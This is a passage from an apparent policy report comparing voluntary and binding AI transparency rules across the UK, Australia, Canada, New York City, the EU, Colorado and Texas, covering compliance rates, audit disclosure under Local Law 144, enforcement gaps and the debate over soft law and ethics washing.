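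Any of this could have raised the numbers without a mandate, and there is some evidence that it did. Ten of the 36 recent records came from councils and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which the mandate does not bind. In a few months these bodies published more records than the whole public sector had in the first 30 months. Some may have been preparing for a similar duty, since the UK government intends to extend the mandate and Scotland had promised something similar.

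The government had already piloted and revised the template with various organisations during the voluntary period, but this produced only six records. The mandate probably mattered most because it gave the central team a reason to follow up with departments that had not replied. Help and obligation worked together, and the figures can't separate their effects.

Departments had a target as well as a duty. According to the Government Digital Service, by December 2025 they had published records for every tool in scope that they had identified as of March 2025. This is an achievement, but the departments drew up the lists themselves, so one that overlooked a system would still count as complete. The target also left out their agencies and any tool they adopted after March. The Sydney researchers reported in 2025 that civil society groups knew of many high-risk systems missing from the register.

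Whether a tool needs a record depends on its use as well as its technology. Software that reads handwriting needs no record if an archive uses it to digitise old documents. It may need one if a department uses it on paper application forms, because people with unusual handwriting could lose out. The distinction is sensible, but an outsider who finds no record can't tell whether the department decided the tool needed one.

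The mandate also affects purchasing. Under the scope policy, departments should not use commercial secrecy too broadly to withhold information, and should make the expected transparency clear in their invitations to tender. A vendor that wants the contract has to accept a public record, even though the mandate binds only the buyer. The record mainly covers how the government uses the tool and is flexible about technical detail, so it should worry vendors less than the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, whose questions many were reluctant to answer.

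The records are meant to increase public trust, but there is little evidence about whether they do. The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of this for March 2026 but gives no results, and no full report appears to be public. It describes the work as an analysis of the published records, which could show whether they are clear, but measuring trust would require asking people. Earlier consultations found that members of the public might not look for the information themselves but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it. The evidence therefore supports the third level, a changed procedure. No source reports that a department altered or dropped a tool because it had to describe it.

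### Australia's transparency statements

Australia's federal government has a similar mandate. Its policy on responsible AI required the agencies it binds to publish an AI transparency statement by February 2025, a short account on their own websites of how they use and oversee AI. The policy encourages corporate government bodies to do the same and exempts defence and intelligence. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, the full University of Sydney study, point out that an agency faces no consequences for ignoring the policy. Courts are also unlikely to enforce it, because Australian judges are reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a policy rather than a statute.

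Estimates of compliance range from 45% to 100%. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate count made in November 2025. The table compares it with the Sydney team's early count and the position of the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy.

| Who counted | Bodies in the count | Bodies with a statement | Share |
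|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | 92 that it considers bound | 92 | 100% |
| Pan and colleagues | 173 that they considered eligible | 101 | 58% |
| Open Forum | 224, including many that the policy only encourages | 101 | 45% |

The numbers of statements are close. Most of the difference comes from the number of bodies that ought to have one, and the government had not published a list of these. The agency shared its list of 92 with the Sydney researchers only after they had published their early results. The list included a health agency that ceased operations in 2014, according to the government's directory, and the researchers found neither a website nor a statement for it. They also found statements from more than 20 bodies that were not on the list.

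After removing clear exemptions, Weatherall and colleagues were left with 30 bodies that might be in scope but for which they could find no statement. These include the Reserve Bank, the Australian Human Rights Commission and the National Disability Insurance Agency. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) notes that the Digital Transformation Agency considers them out of scope. The Digital Transformation Agency may well be right about some, such as the Reserve Bank, which are probably corporate bodies. If all 30 were in scope, and all 92 on the list had complied, the compliance rate would be 75%.

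If the researchers are right, the only office that tracks compliance missed up to 30 breaches. If the agency is right, nobody broke the rule, but the rule doesn't cover the body that runs disability support, where an undisclosed system could do a lot of harm.

Even the lowest rate in the table is far better than the result of Bocacao's search in New Zealand, where one of 29 charter signatories had compiled and published an agency-wide list of algorithms. An Australian statement is much easier to produce, however. Half of those that Pan and colleagues collected have fewer than 500 words, and agencies can fill them without saying much. Weatherall and colleagues read 110 statements and found:

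- 14 that reported no use of AI, and 5 that left it unclear whether the body used any
- 19 that repeated or paraphrased the official standard on how AI affects the public, without adding real information
- 14 that did not address human oversight, 7 of them from bodies that were using AI
- 11 that did not mention an accountable official, which the policy also requires, 8 of them from bodies that were using AI

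The Treasury, for example, rules out any AI that people might deal with directly or be "significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with its AI, that the effects are small, or that the effects are large but a person is involved. The fault is mainly in the standard, which puts three questions into one sentence, so an agency can comply by copying it. IP Australia, the patents and trade marks office, gives a better answer by describing a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and deals directly with the public.

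Pan and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Every statement refers to compliance with regulations, in about eight passages on average, but only 41% define AI. The typical statement requires a college reading level. The researchers had GPT-5 grade the statements, and none earned a point for simple wording. They checked this method against one human expert on ten statements. Other Australian government documents did only slightly better, so the difficult wording has more to do with government writing in general than with AI.

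The Sydney researchers call this "literal compliance", which is a form of decoupling. A stronger penalty would not help much, because the Treasury has already done what the standard requires.

Since December 2025, a new, more demanding version of the policy has required agencies to assess their AI uses and keep an internal register of those in scope, though they don't have to describe the register in their public statements. From 10 December 2026, a statute will also require many agencies to publish information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. That will allow a comparison between a policy and a law on much the same subject.

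### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is also a policy, but unlike the UK and Australian mandates, it carries sanctions. Departments must publish an impact assessment before a system goes into production, so an outsider who knows about a system can look for its assessment and ask why if there isn't one.

Published assessments cannot give a compliance rate, though, because a department has to recognise that the directive applies to a system before assessing it, and any system it overlooks will be missing from the published documents. A researcher could estimate the rate by compiling an independent inventory of federal systems and checking it against the assessments, much as the Sydney team checked Australian websites. Without such a comparison, a long list of assessments is evidence that some departments comply, but not that most do.

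### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which carries fines, has applied since July 2023 to software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Most of these employers are private companies, so we can learn little from the law about public purchasing, but researchers have studied it more closely than any comparable AI rule.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate of 0.4 divided by the men's 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.8. US regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a possible sign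 of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can lawfully publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

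The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a score does so if it is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human conclusion. A company that gives an AI score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 30% needs an audit, but it would not need one if it weighted the score and the interview at 35% each. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, and candidates cannot see the weights.

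Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no sign that an organisation has complied, but can't call this a breach without knowing whether the rule applies. The study lists seven possible explanations for the lack of evidence. The second column of the table is an interpretation of how each would stand under the law.

| Why an employer might appear silent | Would it be a breach? |
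|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is keeping it private | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
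| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the law requires clear and conspicuous posting |

The researchers wrote to the employers and 26 replied, 23 of whom said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply. This is a changed decision, the fourth level of evidence, but to an outsider it looks the same as ignoring the law.

Some employers probably withheld their audits deliberately. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

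Employers have a financial reason not to post their audits. By the study's calculation, an employer that never posts its audit risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, while posting a bad ratio could provide evidence for a much larger discrimination case. The law therefore puts the most pressure to post on employers with good results.

A later search by Gerchick and colleagues found more documents but similar results. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to process applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law. Most of the published audits reported no ratios that would count against the employer, but many tools could still fail the 0.8 test once the researchers allowed for applicants whose sex or ethnicity was missing from the data.

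### Auditing the enforcer

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, reports that the DCWP had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one breach, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible breaches among the same 32. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

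The 17 were possible breaches that nobody has tested in court. But even if the state auditors were wrong about half of them, the city would have missed most of the problems. All 32 companies in the review had posted something, so it would not have reached any that posted nothing.

Complaints were not reaching the DCWP either. State auditors called the city's public hotline with questions about hiring tools, and operators misdirected 75% of these test calls. Complaints were a weak basis for enforcement anyway, because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

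The DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff and that it has a new research and analytics division. The article recommends that companies inventory their automated hiring tools. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

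There still appears to be no public record of a fine under Local Law 144. Law firms earn money from compliance work, so their warnings are not neutral evidence that enforcement is coming. But the warnings show that the threat of a fine can prompt some employers to check their tools before anyone has paid one, which a voluntary questionnaire could hardly do.

The city has similar trouble when it regulates itself. In a follow-up to a 2023 audit, the Comptroller found that New York still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools and that some risk assessments remain voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual report, which a local law requires, documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Both claims can be true,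 because agencies can report more tools each year and still leave some out.

### What obligation adds

Binding rules reach organisations that would not have volunteered. In New Zealand, an agency that made sophisticated use of algorithms could decline to sign the charter, whereas the first phase of the UK mandate included the tax authority, the Home Office and the benefits department, whether or not they wanted to publish. These are among the departments whose tools can do the most harm to an individual, and they have more to lose from scrutiny than, for example, a weather service.

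A duty also gives outsiders grounds for complaint. The government had told UK departments to list their AI, so reporters could write that they were failing to do so. The Sydney researchers could publish the names of 30 bodies and ask why they had no statement. The Comptroller could compare what the DCWP did with what the law required, and got commitments to change. Under a voluntary scheme, an agency without a published document can reply that it never agreed to produce one.

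A complaint does not always lead to a remedy, though. Job seekers have no right to sue under Local Law 144, so they depend on the DCWP to act. An Australian who can't find an agency's statement can write to the agency or a newspaper, but probably can't get a court to order publication. These rules are mostly useful to people with the time and skill to search, such as journalists, researchers and auditors.

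### What a binding rule needs

The scope has to be clear enough for an outsider to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the 391-employer study by one of the organisations behind it, suggests defining tools by what they do. The rule would cover any software that ranks applicants, however much weight an employer claims to give its rankings. Owners of some trivial tools would have to pay for audits that reveal little. But a candidate, a vendor or an inspector can establish whether software ranks applicants, while they can't establish how much weight a hiring manager gives the ranking.

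Someone also has to publish a list of who is bound and keep the resulting documents in one place. The UK has a repository for these documents, which makes its progress much easier to measure. In Australia and New York, researchers had to search site by site. Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it impossible to see whether a tool improved. A central collection would take little time compared with the hundreds of hours the researchers spent. An enforcer would still have to look for tools that nobody declares.

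Enforcement takes staff and a willingness to ask questions before anyone complains. According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 gives the DCWP no power to investigate proactively, although WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. US federal agencies must assess and register their AI systems, and the Sydney researchers report that an agency that fails to do so has to stop using the system. For a public body, this is probably a stronger threat than a fine, which would only move public money around. But it works only if somebody checks the register, and when a rule's start date keeps moving, as with the EU's rules for high-risk AI, there is nothing to enforce in the meantime.

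Disclosure rules also need to make publishing a bad result safer than hiding it, which New York's law does not do. The city could raise the fine for not publishing, or lawmakers could give employers some protection if they publish a poor ratio and fix the tool. That protection would be controversial, because a candidate whom the tool had already rejected unfairly might lose part of a discrimination claim. A minimum ratio would be simpler, because an employer with a bad tool would have to replace it and would then have nothing to hide.

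New York is trying to supply the missing enforcer for its own agencies. Laws the City Council passed in 2025 require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will examine the tools agencies use, evaluate their risks and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. City & State reported in August that the budget had six posts for it, but that the city had announced no further plans.

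## What can voluntary guidance do that binding rules cannot, and at what cost?

Defenders of voluntary guidance usually start from delays like New York City's in setting up its oversight office. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and the law professor Gary Marchant, makes the standard case that passing a law takes time and procedure, while any organisation can write soft law, adapt it when conditions change and use it across borders. In their view, soft law's main weakness is the lack of enforcement, so it works only where people have some other reason to comply.

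### Speed and revision

The GovAI Coalition first met in early November 2023 and published a guide to its finished templates about four months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU signed it on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, changed the timetable. The table lists the new starting dates, as given by the law firm CMS, beside those for a Colorado law.

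| Instrument | Work began | Text finished | Starts to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI templates | November 2023 | March 2024 | When an agency chooses to use them |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring tools | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
| AI Act, AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2028, 12 months late |
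| Colorado's 2026 AI law | October 2025 | May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's timing weakens the usual contrast between fast guidance and slow legislation. Businesses disliked the state's existing AI law. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reports that the governor set up a working group in October 2025 and that legislators adopted its March 2026 proposal almost word for word. The governor signed the result on 14 May. A legislature can therefore replace a statute in about seven months when most of the people involved want the same thing.

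According to the EU's amendment, the delay was caused by late national arrangements for supervising and certifying AI, and by the late arrival of technical standards, which spell out how a company can meet the Act's requirements. These standards are voluntary, so the binding rules were delayed partly because voluntary guidance was late. The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, so lawmakers can respond to a new use of AI during a revision if they have a political majority.

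The comparison also makes the templates look better than they should, because they bind nobody until an agency adopts them. The AI Act will bind companies across the EU, and people reasonably expect longer debate over such rules.

Being easy to revise also has a drawback. In Dubai and New Zealand, newer documents displaced older ones that nobody had withdrawn, so a purchasing officer has to work out which text still applies. For a statute, the officer can settle that question by checking an official journal.

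### Systems that the law leaves out

Most AI systems fall outside any AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and public benefits. It leaves out routine scheduling, customer service triage and classroom personalisation, as well as tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. The British social worker with the faulty Copilot summary was using AI in roughly this last way, so a similar case in Colorado would probably fall outside the law. Some software that checks benefit claims for fraud might also fall outside it, because the act exempts fraud-prevention technology.

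The EU has narrowed its definition of "safety component" to AI systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only to improve efficiency or performance do not qualify, so an electricity company whose forecasting software has that purpose would avoid the high-risk rules for safety components. Dubai's utility, DEWA, scored its load forecasting, leak detection and chatbot on one questionnaire without having to ask whether any of them met a legal threshold.

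Some gaps in the law are deliberate. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) points out that the AI Act exempts law enforcement and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database. New Zealand Police, by contrast, published a stocktake of their algorithms after signing the charter. A voluntary commitment can therefore lead to disclosure that the law doesn't require, but only if the police are willing to publish.

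Voluntary questionnaires can also ask for more than the law does, but vendors can leave the questions unanswered. From January 2027, Colorado will require developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about intended uses, known limitations and, where known, the categories of training data. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the earlier law had also required documentation of testing, a duty that the new act does not spell out. The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet asks for performance results, but more than half of the vendors in the main study gave none.

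Voluntary guidance also covers most systems only in principle. A guide may apply to every system, but agencies use it on the ones they have time for, and time spent scoring a leak detector leaves less for the software used to accuse customers of tampering with their meters. With a legal threshold, a small agency at least knows where to start.

### Candour and learning among peers

People may answer more honestly when the answer can't be used against them. The best evidence comes from officials' and vendors' accounts of discussions around the FactSheet, in which one vendor felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer. New York's hiring law, by contrast, gives employers with poor results a reason to hide them.

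According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Colorado's original law gave companies 90 days after discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination to report it to the attorney general. A company that looked harder for discrimination would have had more to report. The law tried to offset this with a defence for companies that found and corrected their violations.

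A statute can protect candour more directly, although people often credit such protection to voluntary tools alone. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the attorney general can respond to a single complaint by demanding a company's performance metrics and any known limitations of its system. But the company is not liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave.

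Voluntary answers also carry risks for vendors, since a FactSheet can become public. If an official and a vendor speak frankly only in private, residents learn nothing from the conversation. The obvious way to test whether vendors are franker when they answer voluntarily would be to compare what the same vendor tells a friendly buyer and a regulator, but nobody seems to have done this.

The case for peer learning is stronger, because a voluntary group can form before any law exists and include members from many jurisdictions. A large city and a cemetery district can belong to the same coalition without either having power over the other. Colleagues who have already bought a product are also a good source of the worked examples that New Zealand's officials valued.

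But binding rules can also come with this kind of help. The UK held support sessions for departments after introducing its transparency mandate, and the EU's amendment calls for the board that coordinates the AI Act to ensure regular exchange between governments on staff training. The results of voluntary networks, such as the one for New Zealand's practitioners, are also hard to see.

### Does voluntary use prepare people for law?

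Supporters often describe voluntary tools as a rehearsal for legal duties. The best-documented example comes from cybersecurity. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces how a voluntary framework became compulsory for US federal agencies:

- In 2013 a presidential order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write a Cybersecurity Framework. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for private companies that run critical infrastructure.
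- In 2016 federal officials reorganised the yearly security audits of agencies around the framework's five functions. This took no new law and no new order.
- In 2017 another presidential order and a budget memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework. An agency that did badly risked trouble with its IT budget.
- Ohio, Utah and other states later gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security followed a recognised standard such as this one.

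Liu contrasts this with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that the Obama administration published in 2012 and hoped to turn into law. A draft bill followed in 2015. Industry called it excessive, advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu's explanation is that the government controls its own agencies' budgets and contracts but had no similar power over Facebook or Google.

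This is partly convincing, but the federal agencies also had the advantage of a statute that already required them to have a security programme, with a named officer in charge and an annual audit. The voluntary framework gave their existing auditors better questions to ask. Most cities that use an AI toolkit have no auditor to ask such questions, and the Cybersecurity Framework is still voluntary for most of the private companies it was written for. Liu's article also gives no evidence that agencies became more secure.

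Some AI instruments have also gone from voluntary to mandatory, including the UK's transparency standard, ATRS, and the self-assessment that Dubai's transport authority imposed on its own staff. Few public bodies used ATRS while it was voluntary, so most departments had no practice with it before it became mandatory. The officials who ran the standard did learn from the voluntary phase, when they piloted and rewrote the template. This evidence suggests that a voluntary phase prepares the people who write a rule better than the people who must follow it.

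The EU should eventually provide a better test of whether voluntary guidance prepares organisations for binding rules. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces requirements of the AI Act to the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. No one will know whether organisations that used the group's self-assessment comply better than others until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

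### Statutes that reward a voluntary framework

A legislature can also leave a framework voluntary but still give a legal advantage to companies that follow it. In AI, the usual candidate is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to governing, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

Colorado's 2024 law gave voluntary frameworks legal weight in two ways. It required companies to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If an organisation using a high-risk system ran a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework and took other steps, such as an impact assessment, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The law also gave companies a defence if they could prove that they complied with a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct their violations.

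Nobody ever benefited from either provision. Colorado had moved the start date from February to June 2026, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge went ahead. The replacement act does not mention NIST or any other risk framework. It also drops the duty of care and the requirement to have a risk programme, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a US privacy group that opposed the change. Losing the defence matters less because the duty it protected companies against is also gone.

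Texas still has a reward of this kind. Its governor signed the state's act in June 2025, and the act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

| | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law | Texas, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced before anyone enforced it | Applies from January 2027 | In force |
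| Main duties | Reasonable care, risk programme, impact assessment | Tell people about the software, explain bad outcomes, offer human review | No intentional discrimination or incitement to harm; agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| What following a framework earns | A presumption of reasonable care, and a defence for companies that fix violations | Nothing | No liability for violations that an internal review finds |
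| Who can sue | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

In Texas, following NIST's guidance protects a company only if the company found the violation through an internal review and "substantially" complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that finds the same violation through testing or a customer complaint has the same protection without following any framework. Texas law also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whereas companies in Colorado would have had to earn that presumption.

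Many of these violations also require intent. The Texas act bans AI built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on different groups is not enough to prove that intent. A company that meant to discriminate would already know it, so an internal review would rarely be how it discovered the violation. The protection is probably most useful for simpler failures, such as a government chatbot that doesn't tell people it is AI.

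How much a company gains from following a framework also depends on the lawsuits it would otherwise face. Ohio's cybersecurity defence is valuable because customers can sue over a data breach. Colorado and Texas give individuals no new right to sue under their AI laws, so a framework protects a company only from the attorney general. Colorado's legislators budgeted $46,190 for the new act's first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra lawyer's post. A company might reasonably decide that the chance of being investigated is too small to justify the cost of a full risk programme.

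Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so the law keeps up with the technology without another vote. The drawback is that a federal agency, whose priorities shift with each administration, can change what Texas rewards.

Both states' laws could change again. In his signing statement for the Texas act, Governor Abbott instructed agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules. Texas also overrides any ordinance, rule or other regulation that its cities adopt on the use of AI. It is unclear whether this covers a city's internal purchasing policy, but a city can presumably still send a vendor a list of questions. Voluntary tools may therefore survive where a higher level of government has ruled out local law.

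### Ethics washing

The harshest version of the ethics-washing charge is that voluntary guidance exists to prevent regulation. Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, made this argument in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), writing that companies and governments were turning to ethics as an easier alternative to regulation, and that the lack of a fixed standard let organisations choose whichever framework suited them.

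Wagner proposed conditions that a serious ethical framework should meet, including participation by outsiders, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. Neither Smart Dubai's toolkit nor New Zealand's charter meets the condition of independent oversight.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that companies use the language of ethics for their own ends, but objected to critics who then treat ethics itself as worthless. People also use moral reasoning to work out what a law should require. This is a good defence of public argument about AI, but it does little to justify a questionnaire that is easy to pass.

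In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant argues that soft law is more than companies regulating themselves and that it can be enforced. For example, scientific journals could require stem-cell researchers to follow the field's guidelines. A public buyer can put similar pressure on a vendor by making a voluntary standard a condition of the contract, though critics of "regulation by contract" have described problems with this approach.

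Gutierrez and Marchant's database lists 634 soft-law programmes, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019, the last three years the database covers. The public sector created 36% of the programmes, so soft law is not purely a corporate device. Only about 30% publicly mention any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from the same project, counts staff training, an internal committee or a senior manager's commitment as mechanisms, along with checks by an independent third party. The share with outside enforcement must therefore be lower than 30%, unless every programme that mentions a mechanism includes an external one.

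The same article classifies 79% of the database as recommendations, strategies and principles, and 2.5% as certification and voluntary programmes. The count predates New Zealand's charter and the UK's transparency standard, so the figures may be better now. They also measure only what the documents contain, and a committee described on paper may not exist in practice. Still, sceptics have little reason to trust an instrument that doesn't say how it will be carried out.

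None of this proves a motive, since the programmes without a mechanism may simply lack money or attention. Ethics washing is most plausible where an organisation promotes its voluntary commitments while lobbying against a law on the same subject, and an outsider can check whether it does both.

### Does guidance delay law?

Voluntary guidance could delay legislation even if everyone involved is sincere. A minister who can point to a charter faces less pressure to draft a bill, and the officials who would draft it are busy with the charter. Industry can also use voluntary measures deliberately to hold off legislation. *Soft law 2.0*, which favours voluntary programmes, gives the example of video game publishers, who set up a ratings system to keep the government from interfering. The article lists avoiding stricter law among the incentives that make soft law work. Supporters and critics can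 therefore agree that voluntary measures help industry avoid stricter law, even if they disagree about whether that is good.

New Zealand appears to fit the critics' account. Officials planned a timeline for possible regulation alongside the Algorithm Charter, yet six years after its launch agencies still follow the charter voluntarily. But the government that took office in 2023 might well have declined to legislate even without the charter. And if Bocacao is right that existing law is adequate in principle, the lack of oversight matters more than the lack of a new statute.

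Australia is a clearer case of retreat. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and published a voluntary standard with almost the same ten items, so that companies could start early. The main difference was the last item. The mandatory version required an outside assessment to certify compliance, while the voluntary version left this out and asked organisations to engage with the people affected. In late 2025 the government cut the voluntary standard's ten items to six recommended practices, and its National AI Plan then relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails.

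The voluntary standard may have made that retreat easier, because ministers could drop the proposal without leaving companies without guidance. The standard is unlikely to have caused the retreat, since business groups had opposed the guardrails and the government was worried about productivity. Australia has also continued to legislate in another form, through its new privacy rules on automated decisions.

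The EU is the strongest counterexample to the idea that voluntary guidance delays binding rules, since the expert group that wrote its voluntary guidelines also helped persuade the Commission to propose a law. Colorado shows that legislators can delay rules without relying on guidance. The state passed a law, postponed it and then replaced most of it. With so few cases, and with nearly every rich government issuing some kind of guidance, nobody can separate the effect of guidance from the effect of politics.

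The broader trend is also uncertain. In May 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported that governments were moving from voluntary guidelines to legally binding initiatives. It drew on more than 75 submissions and on consultations with governments, companies and civil society. Its examples include the AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty, South Korea's AI law and changes to Portugal's labour code on algorithmic decisions about workers. The working group added that enforcement would be crucial and that binding texts also had gaps. The AI Act, for example, allows companies to export systems that it bans inside the EU.

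Since then the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, Colorado has removed most of its duties and Australia has dropped its guardrails. The UAE, by contrast, has added binding rules through its new decree-law. The EU has also moved one duty closer to guidance. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the amendment requires them only to take measures to support the development of that understanding. The EU's stated reason was the burden on smaller companies, which is also the usual argument for keeping a toolkit voluntary.

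A government that wants guidance to lead to law can make delay harder by committing itself in advance. When it launches a voluntary form, it could announce that the form will become compulsory for its own departments if, say, fewer than half of them have published one within two years. In the UK, a condition like this would have triggered the mandate without a further decision by a minister.
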